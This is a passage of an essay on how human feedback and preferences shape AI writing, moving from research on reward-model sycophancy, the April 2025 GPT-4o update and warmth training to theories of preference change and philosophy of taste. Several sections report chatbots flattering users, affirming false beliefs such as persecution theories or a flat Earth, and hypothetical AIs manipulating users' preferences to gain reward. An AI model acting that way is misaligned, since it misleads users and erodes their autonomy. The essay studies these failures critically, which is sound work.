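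This is good evidence that a biased reward model leads to biased answers. It is weaker evidence about where the bias comes from, because the experiment used finished reward models and didn't vary the human votes they were trained on. Shapira and colleagues also told the model to write answers of each kind, so the 30% to 40% figure may not hold for answers it would write without that instruction.

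In their mathematics, rewards depend on the margin of each vote as well as on which answer wins. Suppose people compare ten pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. The agreeing answer wins nine pairs by 60% to 40% and loses the tenth by 99% to 1%. Each narrow win adds about 0.4 to its total reward and the large loss subtracts 4.6, so agreeing answers have a slightly lower average reward than correcting ones despite winning nine pairs. Harder training can reverse the direction again because it favors the highest scores, and a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can outweigh the low average.

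Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answers. Someone who believes a false claim may prefer the answer that repeats it, while an independent annotator has no such reason to prefer it. They haven't tested this, but it would matter for chatbots, because a thumbs-up normally comes from the person who asked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

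On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. By the following Monday, the company had begun to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

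This episode is the best-known case of user ratings apparently making a model worse, but in what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says only that each of the changes may have contributed and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. OpenAI doesn't report a direct test, which would compare the update with an otherwise identical version that lacked the new reward. The thumbs data is a plausible cause, since the theory predicts this effect, but the published evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from those of the other changes.

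User preferences had a clearer effect on the decision to release the update. OpenAI had first given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI writes that it launched because of the positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong call. Whatever part the thumbs data played in training, the company let users' first impressions outweigh the testers' doubts.

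User feedback also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI spent the two days after the rollout monitoring early use and internal signals, including what users told it, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Earlier user reactions had supported the launch, so a small trial of an update can evidently produce different results from its release to hundreds of millions of people.

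### Warmth and mistakes

The calculations above assumed that rewarding one feature of a reply leaves the others unchanged. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this holds for warmth and accuracy. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each more warmly while keeping its content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself and two versions of Llama, to imitate the warmer replies.

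The warm models made more mistakes on questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of these questions wrong, and the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, and to nearly 12 when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

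Warmth, or something closely tied to it, seems to be responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so most hadn't become less capable in general. The warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap to 7.0 points.

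The researchers in this experiment chose warmth as the goal and trained the models to copy examples, without human feedback, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback causes such mistakes. That would also require evidence that people's ratings push models toward warmth and that warmth learned from ratings has the same side effect. The first is plausible, since people in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial found warm chatbots more engaging. The second is less certain, although Kirk and colleagues made a model warmer by another method and it also became more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness. They also suggest that models may learn to associate warmth with softening the truth before anyone rates an answer, because people often soften the truth to be kind and models learn from human writing.

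The researchers are unsure how large the problem is in commercial chatbots. Developers may train warmth more carefully than the researchers did, and users may rarely combine a sad confession with a factual question. But the training conversations in the experiment weren't especially emotional, and a companion app might use far more intimate ones.

### How users rate conversations that could mislead them

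In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what users of Claude approve of in real conversations. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, looked at conversations that might lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways they otherwise wouldn't have, which they call disempowerment potential. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's theory that relatives and colleagues were secretly persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete messages for users to send to a romantic interest and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

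Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations. But roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of harm.

The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that someone had already acted against their own values or made a judgment that wasn't their own. But when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, it stayed above average.

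The low ratings in the first group are less informative than they look, because the researchers often identified those cases by expressions of regret, such as a user saying that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me". People who have just expressed regret will give more thumbs-down. The high ratings from people who adopted false beliefs are more troubling for anyone who trains on feedback, because those users had no reason to complain. Collecting their ratings later might not help if they still held the belief.

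These results are correlations. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the choice of what to rate had changed.

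They also tested directly whether training would amplify the preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each 32 times, and used one of Anthropic's standard reward models to choose among the answers. If the reward model had shared the apparent taste of Claude's users, choosing from more answers would have produced more disempowering replies, but it made little difference in either direction. The test found no strong amplification, though it could have missed a modest effect because the prompts were artificial and the model that classified the replies was inconsistent.

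### What else goes into training

One likely reason for that result is that Anthropic had trained the reward model to favor honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. No major developer trains its chatbot on users' raw preferences alone. OpenAI says the qualities it rewards include whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written rules for the model's behavior, and liked by users. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes artificial examples based on such written principles, though they say human feedback is still central.

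Other rewards can weaken or reverse a preference. In the two-style example, if user preference makes up only a fifth of the total reward and the other parts score both styles equally, the gap falls from 0.3 to 0.06, and style A appears in 65% of answers instead of 95%. If another part of the reward then lowers style A's score by more than 0.06, style A becomes the less common style.

Other rewards in training help only to the extent that they oppose the preference. A correctness check can catch a reply that agrees the Earth is flat, but not a condolence note with the same structure as the previous thousand or a poem with a predictable rhyme. So the other rewards may remove the most harmful effects of people's preferences while leaving a uniform style in place.

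Anthropic says that rates of sycophantic behavior have declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it hasn't eliminated the problem. But in Maier and colleagues' charity experiment, ChatGPT-5.5 still affirmed people's plans nearly twice as often as human advisers did, even though OpenAI had presumably applied what it learned from the GPT-4o episode to that model. The comparison can't show how much of the model's agreeableness came from human feedback, and an adviser might reasonably approve of a charitable donation.

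The people who give developers their next ratings will also have spent months reading the current models' writing. In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, an AI assistant that sticks closely to its picture of a user's values pulls those values back toward it, even after circumstances have changed.

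## Which preferences count when the AI is changing them

A developer who trains an AI on people's preferences has a further problem if the AI changes those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. The assistant can follow either her earlier rule or her new request. The choice is harder if the assistant helped to change her mind, perhaps because it learned in training that soothing her worries earns more approval than nagging her to eat well. She would then end up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

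### Two chatbots for one person

In an invented case, Ana values an evening with friends at 10 and an evening talking to an AI at 4. After some months of warm conversation with a chatbot, her values are 5 for friends and 12 for the AI. The chatbot's developer could have built it in two ways. A reserved version would encourage her to go out, so she would spend 200 free evenings with friends and her values would stay the same. A warm version would persuade her to stay in and talk on all 200 evenings, and her values would change after the fortieth.

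| Who scores the evenings | Reserved chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as she was at first | 2,000 | 800 |
| Ana as the warm chatbot leaves her | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Ana as she is on each evening | 2,000 | 2,080 |

Ana would at first strongly prefer the reserved chatbot, and later she would prefer the warm one even more strongly. She could hold each preference without being wrong about any fact.

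The compromise in the third row favors a different chatbot depending on how many evenings are counted. After 100 evenings, the reserved chatbot leads 1,000 to 880. The two tie at evening 160, and the warm one leads after that. The third row also adds scores from two different Anas, which makes sense only if a point means the same to both. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute this kind of comparison.

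### A reward function that can change

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, and the AI takes an action that affects the next state. A fixed reward function scores every step. The AI learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that earns the highest expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes her preferences and any beliefs or moods that affect her judgments. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions affect the next θ as well as the next state of the world. The AI now maximizes

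> the sum, over all steps, of R_θ(state, action, next state)

and the developer has to decide which θ scores each step. Ana has two, and each can score any evening, including evenings she spends in the other state of mind. If a single policy were best by every θ the person could reach, the decision wouldn't matter. Where no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous.

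They compare eight objectives. The table's third column applies each one to Ana's 200 evenings, assuming that without any AI she would have kept seeing her friends.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Chatbot for Ana | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self at each step | Warm | Influence that pays off later |
| Final | The self at the end, for every step | Warm | Any influence that leaves people easier to please |
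| Initial | The first self, for every step | Reserved | Holding people to their old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The selves a person would have had without the AI | Reserved | Little help in growing beyond that course |
| Constrained real-time | The self at each step, but the AI must leave the natural course of preferences unchanged | Reserved | Often only inaction |
| Myopic | The present self, ignoring later steps | Reserved at first, warm once she has changed | Influence that pays off at once |
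| Privileged | One self that the developer considers correct | Depends on the self | Whatever that self approves |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each of whom must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Reserved | Often only inaction |

The final objective is more lenient than it sounds, because it scores each policy by the preferences the user ends up with under that policy. The reserved chatbot leaves Ana valuing her evenings at 10 and the warm one leaves her valuing them at 12, so the warm one scores higher, 2,400 to 2,000. What Ana thought of the change before it happened doesn't affect either score.

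Under ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, every self can veto a policy, but some influence is still allowed. In one of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every self Taylor might become agrees that staying stuck is worst, so an AI may push in either direction. Ana's chatbot could also keep her company when all her friends are busy, if both Anas valued an evening alone at only 2 and she still went out on the other nights. But in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues work through, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

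### How ordinary training can reward influence

Current training methods resemble several of these objectives, although developers seldom choose them with those objectives in mind. A recommender system that learns to maximize clicks over a long period resembles the real-time objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob scores a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores the same material at 100. The system loses 100 points at the first step by converting him, but after three steps its total is 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

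Standard training on human feedback resembles the final objective if each word of an answer counts as a step. Annotators judge the answer after reading it, when any flattery or show of authority has already affected them. Over a whole conversation, the same training looks myopic, because it scores only the next reply. It therefore gives a model no direct incentive to change Ana over several months. It can still favor replies that please her now, and enough of these may change her without any plan. Training on a single thumbs-up at the end of each long conversation would create a stronger incentive to change her, since every reply could help earn that thumbs-up.

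A developer could also learn someone's preferences once and then train a model to satisfy them over long simulated conversations. This approach resembles the initial objective. Suppose Charlie endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking when he starts using a therapy chatbot. The chatbot encourages them because he approved of them when the developer collected his preferences, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may sincerely want the chatbot to keep encouraging them.

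An AI that serves a person's original preferences may still change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life and keeps pushing after he comes to hate it.

A short planning horizon rules out slow influence but still allows clickbait, which works immediately and loses users' trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. However, a long horizon can make slow influence worthwhile for the AI, as in Ana's case after evening 160.

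Carroll and colleagues built these small cases to show that each objective can fail. The cases don't show how often real systems fail in these ways, and they assume that the AI knows how it will affect people's preferences, which no developer can guarantee.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a way to remove the incentive without choosing between selves. An AI that maximizes its total score across many requests can gain by steering users toward requests that are easy to satisfy. They would instead have it do its best on each request and have no preference about which requests it gets. A chatbot built this way would comfort Ana as well as it could when she asked, but it would gain nothing if she asked again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build such an AI at scale, and Ana's preferences could still change as a side effect.

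### Changed minds and noisy answers

People also give different answers over time when no AI is influencing them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. People judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in shuffled form so that people wouldn't remember them. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

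On average, between 6% and 20% of answers to a repeated pair went against the person's own usual choice. The rate was lowest when nearly all the facts favored one patient. Flipping a coin every time would give a rate of about 35%, rather than 50%, because the "usual" choice is whichever side came up more often. On the hardest pairs, people therefore went against their usual choice more than half as often as they would have by guessing.

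The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. Models from sessions further apart were slightly less similar (a correlation of −0.12). The 147 people whose answers and models were both steadiest tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. The 153 whose answers and models were both least steady kept using many facts but changed how much weight they gave each one. When the researchers trained AI models to predict individuals' choices, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. Predictions for the least steady group also got worse over time in three of four tests.

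Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow legitimate changes in people's preferences, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore noise from tiredness or wandering attention. But they can't reliably tell the two apart from their data. People who came to use fewer facts in their decisions may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired after deciding about hundreds of kidney patients. They conclude that researchers need to ask for people's reasons as well as their choices.

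Noise may also explain some of the apparent change in principles, since erratic answers make the fitted models differ between sessions. The pairs that people saw twice in one session offer a rough check. Few people revise their moral views that fast, so if participants contradicted themselves as often within a session as between sessions, most of the instability would be noise.

The study asked laypeople about imaginary patients over a few days, so it provides little evidence about how much people's values change over years. It does show that a developer can't treat every new answer as a new preference. An annotator who prefers an AI's condolences in March and a person's in June may have answered differently because they were tired in June, not because their preference changed.

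### Learning, drift and manipulation

Preference drift is any change in what someone prefers over time. Even lasting drift can have very different causes. In learning, a person's preferences change because she has discovered something or gained a skill, and she could give that as a reason. In manipulation, someone or something steers her preferences by means that bypass her judgment. Much drift is neither, as when someone grows fond of a style through familiarity without anyone intending it.

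Scores alone can't distinguish influence that many people would forgive from influence they wouldn't. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges to continue. Her scores are the same as Bob's, but many people would forgive the trainer and not the system that made Bob a conspiracy theorist.

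Suppose Ruth values an hour with easy verse at 10 and an hour with difficult poems at 4. An AI tutor takes her through Dickinson and Donne line by line, and after some months she values easy verse at 5 and difficult poems at 12. These numbers are the same as Ana's, and if the rest of the two cases also matches, seven of the eight objectives must treat the tutor and the warm chatbot alike. The privileged objective can treat them differently, but only because the developer has already decided to trust Ruth's later preferences and Ana's earlier ones. Filtering out noise doesn't help distinguish the cases, since both women would now answer consistently.

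In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) look beyond the scores to people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing to be rid of a racist instinct. People also have preferences about how their preferences form. On this account, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are permissible ways to change preferences, while manipulation and induced addiction aren't. The paper draws on the argument that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want.

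The change in Ruth's preferences is clearly permissible if she wanted to learn to enjoy difficult poems, because the tutor works by showing her what is in them. Whether the change in Ana's is permissible depends on facts that her scores don't include. If she never wanted to care less about her friends, and the chatbot kept her talking by sounding hurt whenever she said good night, it manipulated her. If she had decided that those friends were bad for her and wanted quieter evenings, the same change could be permissible. It is also possible that the chatbot was pleasant, she was tired after work, and staying in became a habit. This may be the most common case, and Franklin and colleagues' distinction doesn't clearly classify it.

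It is also hard to insist strictly that people understand why their preferences changed. Cutting showed students slides of paintings without comment, and this shifted their taste. Ruth may likewise love Dickinson partly because she has read her so often, but few people would say that the tutor had manipulated Ruth.

Meta-preferences can also change. After a year, Ana may be glad that she needs her friends less, and the chatbot may have helped to make her glad. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows why approval after the fact isn't enough. Suppose someone would rather stay childless, but a government nudges them into adopting. The new parent loves the child and is thankful for the nudge, but the government still seems to have overstepped.

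Requiring approval both before and after the change would rule this out, though Pettigrew argues that even this test fails in some cases. The test would also rule out Ruth's tutor if Ruth had resented the difficult poems at first and read them only because her degree required it.

One practical step is to ask people in advance. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) rejects the idea that every significant change in preference is manipulation, and suggests that Facebook could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month. But some users' wishes conflict with the platform's interests, and it might be unethical to respect certain other wishes. Still, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a remedy needs such information, because people want some of the changes in their preferences,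 whether or not the system caused them.

### Limits on how an AI may change people

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and criticize ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. They would let an AI act on its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it affects her preferences and beliefs. The table applies their five limits to Ruth and Ana.

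| Limit | What the AI must do | Ruth's tutor | Ana's warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Avoid setting short-term wants against goals, identity and values | Passes | Fails if she still sees herself as a loyal friend |
| Reflective endorsement | Leave the person content with events when she looks back | Passes | Passes |
| Bounded influence | Keep the size and speed of the change small, compared with a baseline | Passes against a human tutor | Fails against no chatbot |
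| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate | Passes | Fails if she comes to think, wrongly, that her friends don't care |
| Empowerment | Keep her options open when her preferences are uncertain | Passes | Fails if her friends stop inviting her |

These limits separate the two cases, but the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. One simple measure adds up the changes in a person's values. By that measure, Ruth and Ana have both moved 13 points (5 on one value and 8 on the other) from where they would have been without an AI. If a human tutor would have brought Ruth to 6 and 11, she is only 2 points from that baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the comparison in education, which is sensible, but anyone who chooses it has already accepted that teaching may change people a good deal. The maker of a companion app could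 likewise choose a devoted human friend as the baseline, and the app could then pass too.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective, because an AI can satisfy it by changing the person who later judges the change. Empowerment better explains why the cases differ. Ruth can return to easy verse any evening, even if she enjoys it half as much as before, but after 200 evenings without seeing her friends, Ana may find that they are no longer available.

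Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure these things, how strict each limit should be and which baseline to use. They also concede that comparing people with how they would have developed anyway is a poor guide when their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Their proposal is a research program that a developer couldn't yet use to train a chatbot.

### What about teachers and books?

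Teachers and books change what people want. A literature course can leave students bored by verse they used to enjoy, and nobody thinks the lecturer first needed their permission to change their taste. Kanwal and Tran cite Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desire, and Carroll and colleagues point out that changing people is often the whole purpose of a tutor or therapist.

This is a good objection to any rule against all influence, and to ParetoUD, which would have stopped many good teachers. But it doesn't show that influence by AI is harmless, because people hold teachers to standards too. For example, a teacher who made her pupils depend on her praise would have done wrong even if they adored her.

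A book also stays the same whatever its readers come to think, while a developer can train the next chatbot on ratings from people whom the last one changed. Publishers do something similar when they commission more of what sold, but more slowly and with many competing authors. Pupils leave at the end of the year and meet other teachers, but Ana may talk to the same model every evening, as millions of others do. Even a slight influence could therefore shift many people in the same direction.

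Kanwal and Tran suggest that the requirements on an AI system should grow with its influence. By that standard, a companion that remembers its users and talks to them every night needs far more scrutiny than a program that looks up train times.

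## When a preference deserves to be satisfied

Many preferences for AI writing don't come from manipulation. Suppose Helen has never used a chatbot and reads three pairs of texts. She prefers ChatGPT's imitation of Dickinson over a real Dickinson poem, GPT-4's condolences over a crisis volunteer's, and a reply that takes her side in a quarrel over one that questions it. Nobody has manipulated her taste, and she would give the same answers tomorrow. A developer could train a model to give her more of all three. Whether the developer should depends on what makes a preference worth satisfying, which philosophers and economists debated long before chatbots existed.

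### The case for taking Helen at her word

The simplest view is that what is good for Helen depends, in the end, only on what she wants. Harsanyi, an economist, calls this principle preference autonomy in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He was a utilitarian, so he judged actions and rules by how well they make people's lives go overall.

Harsanyi rejected two other ways of measuring how well a life goes. Nineteenth-century utilitarians counted pleasure and pain, but people want many things besides pleasant feelings. Someone who gives a friend a present, for example, mainly wants the friend to enjoy it. The philosopher G. E. Moore counted valuable states of mind, such as those that come with friendship or appreciating art. Harsanyi answered that people don't live only for such states, that it is hard to see how anyone could prove they ought to, and that Moore had no clear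 way to tell which states qualify. So a critic who says that Dickinson would be better for Helen has to show that Helen herself, at some deeper level, wants Dickinson.

Economists apply a similar idea to markets, called consumer sovereignty, in which buyers' choices should decide what firms make, whatever anyone else thinks buyers ought to like. The argument for this is practical as well as moral. Helen knows better than a publisher what she enjoys after a day's work, and she is the one who loses out if she chooses badly. This practical argument is strong for a book of verse but weaker for advice about a quarrel, since she may know only half of what happened and some of the harm from a bad choice falls on her friend.

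Another reason to listen to Helen is distrust of the people who would correct her. In *Distinction* (1979), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used surveys of French people in the 1960s to argue that taste follows class and education. Respondents said which subjects could make a beautiful photograph, and those with more education were more likely to include cabbages. Bourdieu thought that it takes schooling and leisure to see a cabbage that way, and that people who have had both mistake this ability for a natural talent and look down on those who lack it.

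Ducasse, in *Tastes Cannot Be Disputed*, is just as skeptical but doesn't rely on sociology. On this view, when I say that someone has good taste, I mean only that they share my taste, or that I like them, or that I would like them to like me. Nobody can test taste the way an engineer can test whether a tool suits a job, and neither critics' agreement nor centuries of approval proves that a poem is beautiful.

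The MFA-trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study fit this suspicion well, since they agreed about quality far more than general readers did. They may have noticed more, or they may all have learned the same rules in similar seminars. Bourdieu's surveys can't show which explanation is right, because an ability can be more common among children of rich parents and still let them perceive something real, as the ability to read music does.

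### Judges with practice

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume first sets out a view much like Ducasse's. On this view, feelings can't be mistaken because, unlike beliefs, they aren't about anything beyond themselves. If Helen enjoys the imitation Dickinson, her enjoyment can't be mistaken. Hume then points out that nobody applies this view consistently. Anyone who ranked the minor seventeenth-century poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain.

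To explain how one taste can be better than another, Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men try the wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Although the pleasure of drinking was in the drinkers, the two men had tasted something that was really in the wine and that nobody else could taste. In the same way, a reader who notices that nothing is amassing in the line "And felt the world amass" has noticed something that is really in the poem.

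Hume's standard of taste is the shared verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, notice small details, and have practised, compared many works and freed themselves from prejudice. He says a judge needs to read a work more than once because people's thoughts are hurried and confused on a first reading, and because some showy kinds of beauty please at first but soon pall. A judge needs to compare works because someone who has only heard crude ballads can't say how good they are. A judge also has to forget whether the author is a friend or an enemy, so a true judge would probably approve of blind tests.

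Most of the people who rated ChatGPT's poems had little practice and about a minute per poem. Trained writers come closer to Hume's judges. They mostly rejected AI passages when the models were given only instructions and examples, but somewhat preferred those from models trained on a single author's books. So Hume's standard counts against some AI writing but doesn't support a verdict on AI writing in general.

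Critics of the theory ask how anyone can recognize a true judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes the worry that Hume's argument is circular if it defines good works as those true judges endorse and true judges as those who endorse good works. Picking judges by their five qualities avoids the circle, but deciding whether a critic's perception is fine enough or her comparisons are the right ones also takes taste. Hume thinks these are questions of fact that people can argue about like any others.

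Hume's own essay shows how that can go wrong. He thinks nobody could seriously rank John Bunyan as the equal of Joseph Addison, any more than Ogilby as the equal of Milton. Readers today know Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* far better than anything by Addison. Bunyan was a tinker and Addison a government minister, so class may have contributed to Hume's certainty. Later readers corrected the mistake, if it was one, but that took longer than any developer can wait.

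Hume also allows that some disagreements are nobody's fault. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard for deciding which preference was right. Helen's liking for regular rhyme could be an innocent preference of this kind, or it could come from never having read much else, and her rating would be the same in either case.

John Stuart Mill asked less of his judges. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he says that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or nearly all people who know both would choose. If they disagree, the majority decides. One attraction of this test is that Helen could become a competent judge herself. She could learn to read Dickinson well and then see which she preferred.

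But it is hard to know two pleasures equally well at the same time. Mill noticed that people can lose their capacity for the higher pleasures when their work and company give them no chance to use it, so he didn't count their later choices against those pleasures. People can also lose their capacity for simpler pleasures. A woman who has taught poetry for thirty years may no longer be able to enjoy a neat rhyme as she did at twelve, which would make her a poor judge of how much pleasure neat rhymes give.

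### Why should Helen care what critics enjoy?

Suppose ideal critics would get more out of Dickinson. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why that should matter to someone like Helen, who isn't an ideal critic and is happy with what she has. According to *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (mjzenz, 2010), his answer is that the critics' enjoyment helps predict her own. If people with practice find a poem more rewarding, she probably would too once she had practiced. The philosopher Jeffrey Wieand doubts that people can change their taste much, and thinks critics only tell us whether our taste is good or bad. If Wieand were right, Helen would have little reason to listen to critics.

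Levinson's answer is better, but it treats critics' verdicts as predictions of what other people will enjoy, and those predictions can be wrong. As mjzenz points out, a single standard predicts badly when people's responses vary a lot. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study had such varied tastes that neither the experts' verdict nor the majority's would have helped much in predicting what any one of them would enjoy.

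Seeing more detail doesn't always make something more enjoyable, either. In another of mjzenz's examples, a few women have four kinds of color receptor in their eyes instead of three, and may see clashing patches on a wall that looks evenly painted to everyone else. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, adds that people are unlikely to know reliably how an ideal version of themselves would respond to a work, because their character and past shape what they get out of art.

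Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, questions whether everyone has reason to try to perfect their taste. Riggle imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic promises him access to all the beauty in the world if he perfects his taste. Oliver is tempted but also afraid, and Riggle thinks the fear is reasonable because Oliver might stop loving the things he loves. Ending up with the same taste as every other ideal critic isn't the problem, since that would do him no obvious harm. The painter Charles Burchfield wrote that the landscape around his home was all the beauty he wished for, and that he didn't envy Italians their skies. People can be attached to a poem in the same way, and that gives them a reason not to trade it for a better one.

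This is a good defense of a poem that someone has kept by her bed for ten years, but a much weaker defense of a preference formed in a minute. Helen has no attachment to the imitation Dickinson yet, so she would lose nothing by trying the harder poem, and Levinson has given her a reason to. That reason doesn't justify taking the easier poem away.

### What Helen would want if she knew more

Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behavior, from her true preferences, which are what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. His principle is therefore not simply to give people whatever they ask for. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* he calls true preferences informed preferences and gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Ron asks for medicine B because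 he believes it is the best treatment, but B won't work on his type of pneumonia and A will, so his informed preference is for A. A doctor who prescribes A is still going by what Ron wants, since Ron wants to get well.

Harsanyi also excludes spurious preferences, including those people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated. This applies to experts at least as much as to Helen. Someone who claims to love Donne because clever people do has no informed preference for him, even if she owns many books about him.

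Other philosophers tried to say what it takes to be informed. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. The desires that survive count as rational. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asked what a fully informed version of you would want the uninformed you to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A Lonnie who knew both facts would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

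Railton's version suits poems better than it might seem. A Helen who had read widely might love Donne, but she would remember what it was like to start, and might well advise the real Helen to begin with something that rhymes.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised the main objections to these theories in the 1990s. Sobel argued that being fully informed about two ways of life requires knowing what each is like from the inside, which one person can't always do. The experience of an Amish woman who knows no other way of life depends partly on that ignorance, so nobody can fully understand her life while also knowing the alternatives. Rosati argued that someone who had absorbed so much experience would have changed a great deal, and that it isn't clear why her wishes should have authority over the person she used to be.

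A similar difficulty comes up with condolences. Helen can't take comfort in believing that a person wrote a note while knowing that GPT-4 wrote it. Once she knows, she can no longer feel that simple comfort, so she isn't in an ideal position to say how much it was worth.

*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's own reasoning should have led him from informed preferences to happiness. One reason is that many people want others to do well, and a calculation that counts this wish as well as the others' own well-being counts the same good more than once. But Harsanyi's reply to happiness theories in general still has force. People want to have love and respect, and wouldn't accept a perfect illusion of them. If Helen discovered that a friend had automated ten years of birthday messages, she would probably feel cheated about all ten years, even though the messages had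 made her happy.

In practice, nobody can observe an informed preference, so somebody has to estimate it. That person may be tempted to conclude that Helen, if she knew more, would want whatever they already think she should have. *Informed Preference Consequentialism, Contractarianism and Libertarian Paternalism* finds an informed-preference theory behind "nudges", policies that steer people toward supposedly better choices while leaving the others open. It contrasts this theory with an older liberal tradition, defended by the economist Robert Sugden, that rules out paternalism.

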